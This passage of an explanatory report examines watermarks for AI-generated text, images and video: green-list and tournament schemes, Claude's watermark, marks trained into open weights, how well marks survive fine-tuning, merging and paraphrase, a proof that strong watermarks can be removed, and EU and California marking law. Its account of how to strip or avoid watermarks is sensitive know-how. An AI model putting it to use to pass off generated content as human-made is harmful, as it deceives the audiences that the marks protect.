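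Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published a widely used watermark in 2023 that changes this step. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, describe how it works:

1. Before each word, a program combines a secret key with the word or words just written. It uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it. The green list contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary.
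2. The program adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every green word.
3. It draws the next word from the adjusted probabilities.
4. It then makes new lists for the following word, because the preceding words have changed.

A bonus of 2 multiplies a green word's odds against a red word by e², or about 7.4. If "winding" is green, "narrow" is red, and the two are equally likely, the bonus raises the chance of "winding" from 50% to 88%. A red word that started with a 99.9% chance would stay above 99%. The watermark therefore has the most effect where several words are plausible.

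To check a text, a detector with the key recreates the lists and counts the green words. Suppose the text has T words and g of them are green. In unmarked text, each word has a chance γ of being green, so the expected number is γT, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The detector calculates how many standard deviations the count is above that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green at each word, an unmarked text of 200 words would have about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high.

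Suppose someone without the key heavily rewrites the text. The replacement words are green only about half the time, and each one changes the lists for the words after it. If the count of green words falls to 108, z is about 1.1. About one unmarked text in seven would have a count at least that high, so the detector can no longer identify the text's source.

If the developer accepts wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked texts, the threshold is a z of about 2.33, which takes 117 green words out of 200. A stricter threshold leads to fewer false accusations but misses more marked text. Both errors are easier to avoid in longer texts. If 65% of the words are green, z is about 2.1 for 50 words, 4.2 for 200 and 8.5 for 800.

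### The watermark in Claude

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with EU law. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024.

SynthID-Text chooses words by tournament instead of giving green words a bonus. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) describes the simplest form, which has one round between two words. The program draws both candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, then uses the key and the preceding words, usually four, to assign each a 0 or a 1. A 1 beats a 0, and a coin toss that also depends on the key settles ties. Averaged over all possible keys, every word is exactly as likely to appear as it would be without the watermark. The full method uses several rounds.

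The detector counts the words with a 1. About half the words in unmarked text have one, so the formula for z still applies to one round, with γ equal to 0.5. In marked text, the chance that a word has a 1 is ½ + (1 − C)/4, where C is the chance that the two candidates are the same word. If "winding" and "narrow" are equally likely, C is 0.5 and the chance is 62.5%. With ten equally likely words, it is 72.5%. If only one word is possible, it is 50%, the same as in unmarked text, so there is no watermark to detect.

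Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text on about 20 million live responses from its Gemini models and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings. Anthropic also found no effect on Claude's writing in its own tests.

Anthropic says a watermark match means only that Claude was probably involved at some point, so it can't distinguish an essay Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. The absence of a match does not show that a person wrote the text, because another company's model might have written it, with a different key or method. The watermark also contains no information about the user. It works poorly on short passages and wherever the wording is nearly fixed, as in computer code or the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. If Claude only proofreads a text, a detector has little to find because most of the words are still the author's. Lightly editing Claude's text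 probably leaves some of the watermark in place, but completely rewriting it removes the watermark.

By December 2026, Anthropic had also added the watermark to many older models. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from six of these models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes certain sampling settings, such as how random the word choices are. The watermark therefore depends on the sampling step even on the company's own servers.

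### Why the watermark is optional on a downloaded model

A model's weights only produce scores for possible next words, so whoever runs a downloaded model also chooses the program that uses those scores to pick words. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a user can draw words from the model's own probabilities, so the text never has a watermark. Someone who uses ordinary software with no watermarking step may not know that one was possible.

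A developer could publish a watermarking program alongside the weights and ask people to use it. The watermark would then be a self-report by the downloader, and no third party, like a bank or employer, would independently report the same fact. Honest users might comply, but the maker of the fake mayoral video has no reason to.

### Putting the watermark into the weights

Developers can instead train the model itself to give certain words higher scores. In a method called distillation, they apply a watermark to one copy of the model, the teacher, and train another copy, the student, to imitate the teacher's probabilities. They then release only the student, whose text contains the watermark even with ordinary sampling. Anyone who runs the model unchanged therefore produces watermarked text, whether or not they choose to disclose that AI wrote it.

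*OpenStamp* changes only the model's final layer instead of retraining the whole model. Before each word, the earlier layers summarise the text so far as a list of numbers, h. The final layer multiplies h by a table, U, to give the word scores, Uh. Bakshi and colleagues add a second table, ΔW, so the scores become Uh + ΔWh. The added term raises the scores of words on one of a fixed set of green lists, or on a blend of several.

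ΔW combines three smaller tables. The first converts h into numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. The second uses those numbers to choose among the green lists, and the third holds the bonuses for each list. Because the choice depends on meaning rather than on the exact preceding words, a paraphrase tends to lead to the same list.

For each word in a text, *OpenStamp*'s detector takes the logarithm of the ratio of the word's probability under the marked model to its probability under the original, then averages these values. Marked text scores higher because the marked model favoured those words when it wrote them. When Llama 2, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 200-word continuations of news articles, the detector found at least 99.9% of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. Rival methods that also work on open weights found between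 45% and 87% at similar text quality. After another AI model paraphrased the marked texts, the detector still found 91% of those written by Llama and 79% of those written by Mistral, another open-weight model. On three standard tests of ability, the marked Llama did about as well as the original.

This method requires the developer to keep the original final layer private, because anyone who had it could compare it with the released version and find the change. It therefore can't protect a model whose original weights are already public. Bakshi and colleagues released marked versions of four popular open models, but people can still download the unmarked originals. The detector also has no single false-positive rate, because typical scores for unmarked text depend on who or what wrote it.

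*OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of distillation, which is that the student only partly learns the teacher's fixed rule for choosing green words, while the detector still tests for the full rule. Their method, OpenMark, replaces the fixed rule with a small neural network trained together with the student. The rule can then become easier for the student to learn, and the detector uses the final version. During training, OpenMark also estimates which small change to the weights would do most to erase the watermark, and adjusts the model so that such a change has less effect.

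On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, OpenMark's detector found 92% of watermarked texts at a threshold meant to give 1% false positives. The actual false positive rate was 1.06% on human writing and 1.28% on text from the same model without the watermark. The best earlier method in the comparison found 84%.

OpenMark reduced quality slightly. Xue and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words another model would have to choose among at each step. Lower values usually mean more natural text. Perplexity was 3.6 for the original model, 4.2 with OpenMark and 4.9 with ordinary distillation. Accuracy on four reasoning tests fell by less than half a percentage point.

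### What survives when people adapt the model

People who download models often change them for reasons unrelated to watermarks. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. Fine-tuning trains the model further, for example to improve its mathematics. Merging combines the weights of two related models to get the strengths of both. Xue and colleagues measured how many watermarked texts their detector could still find after each of these changes to Llama 3.

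| Change to the model | OpenMark, 5% false positives | OpenMark, 1% false positives | Best earlier method, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 94–98% | 79–91% | 94–95% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 57% | 28% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 300 steps | 70% | 43% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 1,500 steps | 37% | 17% | 23% |
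| Fine-tuning on computer code, 1,500 steps | 39% | 17% | 30% |

Quantization does little harm to the watermark because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning does much more because ordinary text doesn't favour green words, and a model trained on it gradually stops favouring them.

With a detection rate of 37% and 5% false positives, a detector can be wrong about most of the texts it flags. Suppose a fact-checker tests 1,000 texts, 100 of which come from the model after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics. The detector flags 37 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. At the stricter threshold, it flags 17 of the model's texts and 9 of the others, and misses 83 of the model's texts.

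Other experiments show that the damage depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues put a watermark into Llama 2 by distillation. They tested light fine-tuning, which adjusts the model through a small add-on, and full fine-tuning. After 2,500 steps of light fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector found the watermark in 99% of general texts, at a 5% false-positive rate. After 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web pages, it found the watermark in 22%. None of the five methods they tried did better than 29% in the web-page test.

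Fine-tuning can also weaken a watermark mainly in the subject it covers. When Bakshi and colleagues trained their watermarked Llama 2 model to follow instructions, the detector still found all its news text but only 70% of its answers to instructions. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found larger losses after fine-tuning watermarked models on subjects such as German and mathematics. At a 1% false positive rate, detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% in the fine-tuned subject and 28–40% elsewhere.

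Merging matters because people have published more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. Scharff and colleagues train a model to keep its watermark after merging. At each training step, they temporarily mix the marked weights with the unmarked original in a random proportion, and train the marked model so that the mixture also produces the watermark. In one common kind of merge, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points over ordinary distillation, without reducing quality more than distillation already does. Merging two fine-tuned descendants of the marked model restored some of the watermark that fine-tuning had weakened, since both had inherited part of it. But fine-tuning alone still does most of its usual damage to the watermark.

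More training on marked text might help a watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, old model, on about 9 billion words or parts of words instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detection rate at 5% false positives was 91% to 96%, compared with 66% for the shorter training. After fine-tuning on web text, the gain was smaller, from 73% to between 79% and 84%. That much training would be expensive for a large model, and the best open-weight models of late 2026 are far larger than any in these experiments.

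A watermark in the weights is most useful against people who run a model exactly as they downloaded it. That could be a large group, including many who never think about disclosure. But a person who wants to deceive needs only one good alternative, such as a derivative with a faint watermark or a model that never had one. Adding a watermark to a new model also doesn't change the unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

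### Watermarks in image models

Many image generators work in two stages. One network gradually refines random noise into a compressed description of a picture, and another, the decoder, turns that description into pixels. *GaussMarker* (2025) describes two ways to train a watermark into such a model. Stable Signature changes only the decoder, so that every picture contains a fixed hidden signature that a separate program can read. AquaLoRA changes the first network, which contains most of what the model has learned about pictures. Its developers chose that network so that the watermark would be harder for someone with the weights to remove.

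These image watermarks are fragile too. *When There Is No Decoder* (2025) found that after some changes to the picture or the model, the program correctly recovered only 47.92% of the ones and zeros in the signature, no better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Newer methods try to make watermarks work in more derivative models or to hide them better. Many people customise an image model with an adapter, a small add-on file that gives pictures a particular style. *AuthenLoRA* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the watermark into the adapter along with the style, so that any picture made with the adapter carries it. The paper reports far fewer false positives than earlier methods. This approach could identify pictures from a derivative even if the original model has no watermark, but only if the adapter's maker wants them to be traceable.

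*AngelFingerprint* (2026) watermarks the output of Stable Diffusion 3, an open-weight image model, by changing only the values of the model's weights. There is no separate watermarking component, so a user has nothing obvious to delete. The watermark is a faint grid that is hard to see without close inspection, and it hardly changes standard measures of picture quality. Xue and colleagues also tested an existing watermark on an image model. They detected 90% of the model's pictures with a 1% false positive rate, while a standard quality measure worsened by 4.6%. All these results are for still images, so they don't show how well such watermarks would work in video.

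### A proof that determined users can remove any watermark

Better engineering cannot make a watermark unbreakable if a mathematical result from 2023 applies. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably harming the quality of the output. A weak watermark only has to survive particular changes, such as replacing a limited share of the words. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

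- The attacker can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether a new answer to the same request is at least as good as the old one.
- The attacker can make random changes to an answer that have a reasonable chance of preserving its quality. Over many changes, these must be able to lead to any part of the range of good answers.

For any watermark that meets these conditions, an attacker can, with high probability, produce an answer that is as good as the original and has no detectable watermark. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the watermarking method, and doesn't need the weights of the marked model or of any equally capable model.

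The proof relies on the fact that a useful detector must rarely flag unmarked text. Suppose a teacher sets an essay question that students could answer well in millions of ways. If the detector flags only 1% of unmarked essays, nearly all the possible good essays must pass as unmarked. A cheating student only needs to end up with another essay that would get the same grade, even if its meaning differs from that of the marked one.

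The assumptions do not always hold. Many mathematics problems, for example, have only one good answer, so there is no range of answers to move through, although a developer couldn't have watermarked that answer either. A forger who needs one exact wording would also have fewer acceptable alternatives than the student. But Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI improves, because judging an answer is usually easier than writing it.

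The researchers tested the idea on three text watermarks. For the green-list method, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6. Another AI model compared the texts before and after, and only slightly preferred the originals. An accompanying article, *Watermarking in the Sand* (Edelman, Zhang and Barak, 2023), calls this a proof of concept and says it was neither perfect nor very efficient.

The theorem applies to commercial services as well as to downloaded models, so closing off open weights would not make watermarks secure. But open weights make evasion much easier, since someone who controls an unmarked model has no watermark to remove. Weak watermarks can still help developers keep AI text out of their training data, and they make large-scale deception less convenient. Edelman and colleagues advise regulators to base rules on what watermarks can realistically do.

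### Testing watermarks instead of promising too much

Delbianco and colleagues offered one way to follow that advice in October 2026. They accept the theorem but point out that it doesn't make every watermark useless. EU law requires robustness only as far as technically feasible, so they propose that providers should state which changes their watermarks can survive, at what text length, and with what error rates. An outside tester could then check those figures, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated auditors' readings.

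They begin by calculating how much evidence editing destroys. Suppose an editor without the key replaces each word with probability δ, and the watermark on a word depends on that word and the h words before it. The evidence at a position survives only if none of those h + 1 words changes, which has probability (1 − δ)^(h+1). With h = 4, replacing 10% of the words leaves the evidence intact at 59% of positions. In the 200-word example, the 30 extra green words would fall to about 18, and z from 4.2 to 2.5.

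The detector cannot identify which positions survived, so it must average over all of them. To recover the original confidence, the text would need to be nearly three times as long (1/0.59²). A provider that counted only the surviving positions would expect to need 1.7 times the length. In simulations, that mistake roughly doubled the share of edited words a provider would claim its watermark could withstand.

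Their detector can also return "inconclusive". The provider collects texts it knows are marked and texts it knows are unmarked, all similar in length, language and amount of editing, and compares each disputed text with both groups. Suppose each group has 499 texts, and three of the unmarked ones score at least as high as the disputed text. Counting the disputed text itself gives 4 out of 500, or 0.8%. If the provider allows 1% false accusations, it can reject the possibility that the text is unmarked. Suppose also that 119 of the marked texts score as low as the disputed text or lower, which gives 120 out of 500, or 24%. If the provider allows 10% wrong dismissals of marked texts, it can't reject the possibility that the text is marked. The detector therefore reports that the evidence supports a watermark. If the provider could reject both possibilities or neither, the result would be inconclusive.

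This procedure keeps both error rates near their limits on average, but it often gives no answer. In a simulation with 10% of words replaced, the result supported a watermark in only 24% of marked 200-word texts and was inconclusive in about two-thirds. At 3,200 words, it supported a watermark in 90%. Disputes are likely to concern reviews and single messages, which are often short. The simulation used invented word probabilities and one tournament round, so the percentages for a real watermark could differ considerably. It also did not include paraphrasing or translation.

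The comparison texts must resemble the disputed one. When Delbianco and colleagues used unedited texts as the comparison for texts with 15% of their words replaced, the detector missed between 80% and almost 100% of the watermarked texts, instead of the intended 10%.

Open weights would make such mismatches common. A developer can test its watermark on the model it releases and on a few typical modifications, but it has no sample texts from a derivative that someone trains privately. If fine-tuning has weakened the watermark, a detector set up for the original model will probably classify much of the derivative's text as unmarked. The developer could correct this if the derivative's maker supplied samples, but someone who trained it to avoid detection would have no reason to supply them.

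## The European Union's duty to mark AI output

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required AI output to be marked since August 2, 2026. The duty applies to complete AI systems and not to models on their own, so a laboratory can publish open weights without any marking and still comply.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) requires providers, meaning anyone who puts an image, video, audio or text generator on the EU market, to give its output a machine-readable mark and give people a way to detect it. The method must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' methods as far as technically feasible, though providers can take cost into account. Some output needs no mark, including computer code, spelling corrections and translations.

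Article 50(4) requires deployers who make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, with a label that people can see or hear. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, extend this definition to people and events that could plausibly exist. It would then cover the video of the mayoral candidate pocketing cash, but not a video of a dragon landing on the town hall. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The rules are lighter for obvious satire and art, so that the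 label does not spoil the work.

Viewers cannot see a mark, so it does not replace a label. Under the Guidelines, a provider has informed viewers in time if they can get a detector result when they decide to check. A viewer who never suspects the mayoral video therefore gets no warning from its watermark.

Providers whose systems were already on the market on August 2 had until December 2 to start marking, but deployers had to label deepfakes from August. Nobody has to mark or label images, audio or video made before then.

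The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

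### Whom the duty covers when the weights are open

An open-source licence does not exempt a system from Article 50. Someone who publishes a free, ready-to-use image generator must ensure that it marks its pictures. But according to the European Commission, someone who publishes only a component, such as a model for others to build into a system, has no duty under Article 50. The Commission encourages model developers to add marks where feasible.

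It can be hard to tell a component from a system. A file of weights is clearly a component, but a download that also includes a program with a "generate" button looks more like a system, since people can use it without adding anything.

Suppose a lab publishes the weights of a video model, a company builds an app on them, and a private person downloads the same weights and runs the model at home.

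The laboratory has no duty to mark what other people make with the weights. If it also sells access to the model through a website in the EU, it is the provider of that service and must mark the service's output.

The company is the provider of its app, even if the app is free and the company is outside the EU. It can rely on a watermark that the laboratory trained into the weights, but it is still responsible for making sure that watermark is good enough. If the company fine-tunes the model and the watermark weakens, the company has to add another mark. An advertising agency that uses the app to make a deepfake is a deployer and must label the result.

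The private person has no duty to label the video, because the Guidelines exempt individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. (Many law-firm notes describe the May 2026 draft, which differed on this point.) The exemption does not cover people who regularly earn money from the activity or who act for an organisation. A campaign worker would therefore have to label the mayoral video, and so would someone who lives off the advertising revenue from such videos.

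| Who | Must mark output? | Must label deepfakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that publishes only weights | No, only encouraged | No |
| Laboratory that runs its own video service | Yes | Only those it makes itself |
| Company whose app uses the weights | Yes | Only those it makes itself |
| Advertising agency that uses the app | No, the app's provider must | Yes |
| Private person who uses the app | No, the app's provider must | No |
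| Private person who runs the weights at home | Probably not | No |

The last row includes "probably" because the exemption for private use covers only the duties of deployers, and a hobbyist might count as a provider. An individual can be a provider, and so can an organisation that develops a system for its own use. A lawyer could argue that a hobbyist who combines weights with other software has also developed a system for their own use. The Guidelines give only organisations as examples of this and do not discuss hobbyists. Even if a court accepted the argument, an authority would rarely know who the hobbyist was.

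Foreign providers can also argue that the Act doesn't cover them. It applies to them if people in the EU use their systems' output, but under the Guidelines, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not be enough on its own. MiniMax's licence bars people in the EU from using the H3 weights without permission, so the company could call any such use unauthorised. It may not need this argument, because the weights alone are probably only a component of an AI system.

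### The Code of Practice

Article 50 does not say which marks to use. Independent experts set out the details in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues), published in June 2026. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that signatories can rely on the code to show they comply with the Act.

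The Code requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. The metadata can provide a clear, verifiable record of a file's origin, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. The watermark is part of the picture, so it may survive the screenshot. Copied and pasted text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short texts need no mark.

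Signed metadata is less secure when the software runs on the user's own computer. A signature is trustworthy only if outsiders can't get the secret key that produces it, and an app that signs files on a laptop may have to store the key there. Someone who extracted the key could attach a false record with a valid signature to any file. The Code waives its rules on protecting keys where secure handling is impossible, and gives local use as an example.

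Signatories must offer a free detector for their marks. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of files, but not authorities, journalists, fact-checkers or researchers. Companies may restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, because these watermarks are less reliable. For now, a fact-checker may have to try one company's detector after another. By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example by adding to each file a public signal that shows which detector to use.

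None of these detectors would identify a mayoral video made at home without a mark as AI-generated. Doing so would take a forensic detector, which looks for unintended traces of AI generation. Bontcheva and colleagues judged that forensic detectors were not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. The Code makes them optional and lets companies restrict the results to experts.

### How marks in open weights became optional

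An early version of the Code, the *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025), would have gone further by requiring signatories that release open weights to build a mark into them during training. This was meant to let companies that use the weights in their own systems rely on the signatory's mark and detector. The law firm Cooley noted in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the draft included this measure despite the Act's partial exemptions for open-weight models.

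According to the draft's glossary, such a watermark can only be so secure, because the downloaded model has to contain the key in some form. A skilled user might work out the key from the weights, then remove the watermark or add it to other content.

The requirement was gone by March 2026, when the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) only encouraged model developers to add marks. According to its introduction, the experts had made voluntary any measures they thought went beyond the Act. The second draft also made optional the forensic detectors that the first draft had required from many model developers. Signatories generally have to prohibit the removal of marks, but the second draft made a note in the documentation sufficient for open-source releases.

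The final Code still only encourages model developers to mark output, and its guidance on watermarking is less useful for open-weight models than the second draft's. The second draft listed training as one of the stages at which a company could add a watermark. The final text gives two examples, adding the watermark while the system generates the content or adding it to the finished content. Anyone running a downloaded model controls both steps and can skip them. Developers may still train a watermark into the weights, but the Code's watermarking measure no longer mentions this option.

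WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, asked the experts to restore the original requirement. It argued that commercial systems would carry marks while nobody would have a duty at any stage when open weights were used privately, and that people who spread disinformation deliberately would use this gap. WITNESS accepted that fine-tuning and merging can damage a watermark, but argued that an imperfect measure would still create some friction. It proposed that laboratories add the watermark, people who fine-tune a model preserve it where they can, and hosting sites check that models still have it.

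The best argument for dropping the requirement is that Article 50(2) covers providers of systems, and a code that helps them comply can't easily create a duty for developers whom the Article leaves out. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page states that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. WITNESS thought the requirement was within the Act's scope but left that argument to others.

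According to WITNESS, open-source developers objected mainly that embedding marks in model weights was technically difficult and of limited use. The experiments on fine-tuning partly support this objection, although a mark that fine-tuning erases can still identify output from the unmodified model.

Restoring the requirement would probably have helped less than WITNESS hoped, because the Code is voluntary. A lab that didn't want to mark its weights could have declined to sign, and someone planning to deceive voters could have chosen that lab's model. The requirement's removal mainly affects casual users, whose videos would have been marked automatically, and small companies, which now have to arrange their own marks.

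### Which open-weight developers signed

By November 18, 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code on marking, according to the European Commission (2026). They include many developers that have released open weights:

- Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Mistral
- Cohere and Aleph Alpha, which make language models for businesses
- Black Forest Labs and Bria, which make image models
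- Resemble AI, which makes speech models

Several of the largest companies have not signed. Non-signatories include the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent, Z.ai and MiniMax, the American companies Nvidia and Amazon, and the British image-model developer Stability AI. Among them are the makers of the leading open-weight model (Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro), the leading American open-weight model and the leading open-weight model for video with sound.

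A company can decline to sign the Code of Practice without breaking the law. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), it must then show in some other way that its systems comply, and it may have to compare its own measures with those in the Code. It can also expect more requests for information. That gives Alibaba or Tencent a reason to mark the output of any service they offer in the EU, but it doesn't affect model weights that they publish without an AI system.

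A company can sign without building a mark into its open weights. Meta's signature commits it to marking what its own AI services produce in the EU. A developer can also voluntarily sign for its models. The commitments then apply to those models "as appropriate", but model-level watermarking is still only encouraged. The public list does not show which companies, if any, signed on that basis.

### What happened to compliance

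Before the duty applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 image generators and found that 19 (38%) had adequate watermarking and only four (8%) labelled deepfakes.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test since August 2026. The results would have been hard to interpret, because older systems could lawfully leave their output unmarked until December 2. Some evidence suggests that the law has changed what companies do. Anthropic, for instance, gave EU law as its reason for watermarking Claude's text. But one company's announcement can't show how many others have done the same, or how well their marks work.

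A new test of the same 50 systems would show whether providers comply, but not what share of deceptive content carries a mark. Suppose people make 1,000 deceptive videos a month, 600 with commercial services and 400 with downloaded models that add no mark. If 38% of the commercial videos are marked, 228 of the 1,000 carry a mark. If every service complied, 600 would. But if the makers of 200 commercial videos switched to downloaded models to avoid the mark, only 400 would. The test would then find 100% compliance, although 60% of the deceptive videos had no mark.

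That example assumes that the marks work. A common worry about such rules is symbolic compliance, in which a company sets up and documents a procedure without achieving its purpose. The Code leaves room for this. It calls for low error rates but sets no maximum. Signatories must assess how well their marks resist deliberate removal, but they need not reach any particular level of resistance. Until recognised tests exist, they can use their own. A company could therefore install a weak watermark, test it under easy conditions and document the results.

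Outsiders would not see that file, because signatories have to show it only to authorities that ask for it. WITNESS objected that internal records make nobody accountable and asked for public summaries of the test results. The final Code does not require these summaries. The companies are in a similar position to the factories in Gujarat, which chose and paid their own auditors under the old system.

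But outsiders can use the detectors. A researcher could generate 1,000 pictures with a company's service, crop and compress them as social media users do, and submit them to the company's detector. If it recognised only 300, the researcher could publish the result and send it to the authority with a complaint. The authority could then demand access to the marking system and fine the company. Text is a little harder to test because companies can restrict access to text detectors, but they must still let independent researchers use them.

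Marks can also be useful even if they do not stop determined liars. Most people who generate a picture do not plan to deceive anyone and have no reason to remove the mark. If the picture later circulates without its original caption, a platform can use the mark to tell viewers that it is artificial. However, the Act does not require platforms to preserve marks, and the Guidelines and the Code only encourage it, so whether platforms do so depends partly on other laws.

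The reply is convincing for commercial services, provided researchers run such tests and authorities act on the results, because weak marks would then be risky for a company with customers and revenue in the EU. The reply doesn't hold for the mayoral video made at home, because no company has to supply a detector for it and the authority has no provider to fine.

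## Duties on model-hosting sites and content platforms in California and China

No authority can watch everyone who runs a video model at home, but the maker of the mayoral video probably downloaded the weights from a well-known website and needs a large platform to reach many voters. California has imposed duties on the sites that offer models and the platforms that carry content. China's labelling rules focus on platforms and app stores.

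### What AI companies must do in California

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) took effect on August 2, 2026, the same day as the EU's marking duty. It requires companies to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio made with their AI systems, and to offer the public a free tool that reads it. The mark must give the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. AI-generated text needs no mark, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

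The law originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. On September 30, the governor signed an amendment, SB 1000, which took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the law now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, however few people use it. A hobbyist who publishes a modified image model might therefore have the same duties as Google.

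SB 1000 also ended the companies' duty to offer users a visible label. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that visible labels are the easiest way for people to learn where content came from.

### When a customer removes the mark

Companies often license their models to other businesses, which may then remove the marking step. Under the original Act, a company that learned of this had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. Developers of open models could not always do that, because some common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, are irrevocable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) says the amendment makes the law compatible with common licensing practices.

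Suppose a company licenses its video model to a film studio and learns at noon on Monday that the studio has deleted the marking step. Under the new rule, the company has until noon on Thursday to end the studio's licence or send it a notice. If the notice arrives at noon on Thursday, the studio has until noon the next Monday to restore the mark or stop using the model, including any copies, and to tell the company which it did. If the studio does neither or doesn't reply, the company must report it to California's Attorney General.

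This is a third-party report, like a Danish bank's report of a customer's interest, except that the bank records the interest anyway, while the company has to find out what its customer did. SB 1000, as published by CalMatters (2026), expressly does not require companies to monitor or investigate their licensees. TechNet, a technology industry group, had complained that an earlier version made model developers police their customers. Not having to monitor removes much of that burden, but it also gives developers a reason not to look, because they have to confront a customer only if they discover a violation.

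The duty also applies only to licensees the company can identify, which excludes anyone who downloads open weights without giving a name, even if the licence covers them.

### Whether a hosting site can offer bare weights

From January 1, 2027, hosting sites may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that does not place the marks the Act requires. The Act defines a hosting site as one from which California residents can download a system's source code or weights, for money or for free. The rule therefore clearly applies to Hugging Face, but its effect on most of the files there is much less clear. SB 1000 did not amend this part of the law.

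It is unclear whether weights alone are a "system". The Act defines artificial intelligence as a system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. A file of weights can't do that until a program runs it, so a site could argue that it offers only a component, as it could under EU law. The best reply is that the legislature mentioned weights when it defined hosting sites. If weights never counted as a system, the ban would miss much of what people visit those sites for. A court would probably find this reply more persuasive, but the drafting is poor. The definition is missing at least one word, and the ban uses a slightly different term from the one the Act defines.

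If weights do count, it is hard to see how they could comply. A developer can train a fixed signature into an image model, but the weights contain no clock, so they can't add the time and date to each picture. Other software has to do that, and whoever runs the model can delete that software. The Act also requires a mark to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", and no watermark in open weights has yet met that standard against someone willing to retrain the model.

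However, companies have to add marks only as far as technically feasible. A developer could argue that a mark meeting the Act's standard isn't feasible in downloadable weights, so its model complies without one. If a court agreed, the ban would hardly affect weights released on their own. If it disagreed, hosting sites might have to withdraw nearly every open image, video and audio model, including those that businesses lawfully combine with their own marking software. A compromise would be to let sites offer weights with a marking program that is switched on by default, which casual users would mostly leave on.

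The word "knowingly" limits the ban further. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 image models, and 60,000 of them add no mark. The site may know that many of its models are unmarked without knowing which ones. If a researcher tests 50 of the unmarked models and sends the site the results, the site knows about those 50 and has to act. A site would also have difficulty denying that it knew about a model whose description says it has no watermark. But the Act does not require sites to test models, so a site that never checks may face less legal risk than one that checks carefully.

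The penalties are also weaker for hosting sites. Anyone who violates the Act can owe $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for AI companies, large platforms and camera makers, but not for hosting sites. An AI company that fails to mark its output for a year could therefore owe $1,825,000. A hosting site that offers one unmarked model for a year would owe $5,000 if a court treated that as a single violation. A court might instead count each download, which the Act neither requires nor rules out.

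### Deepfake models that moved to another site

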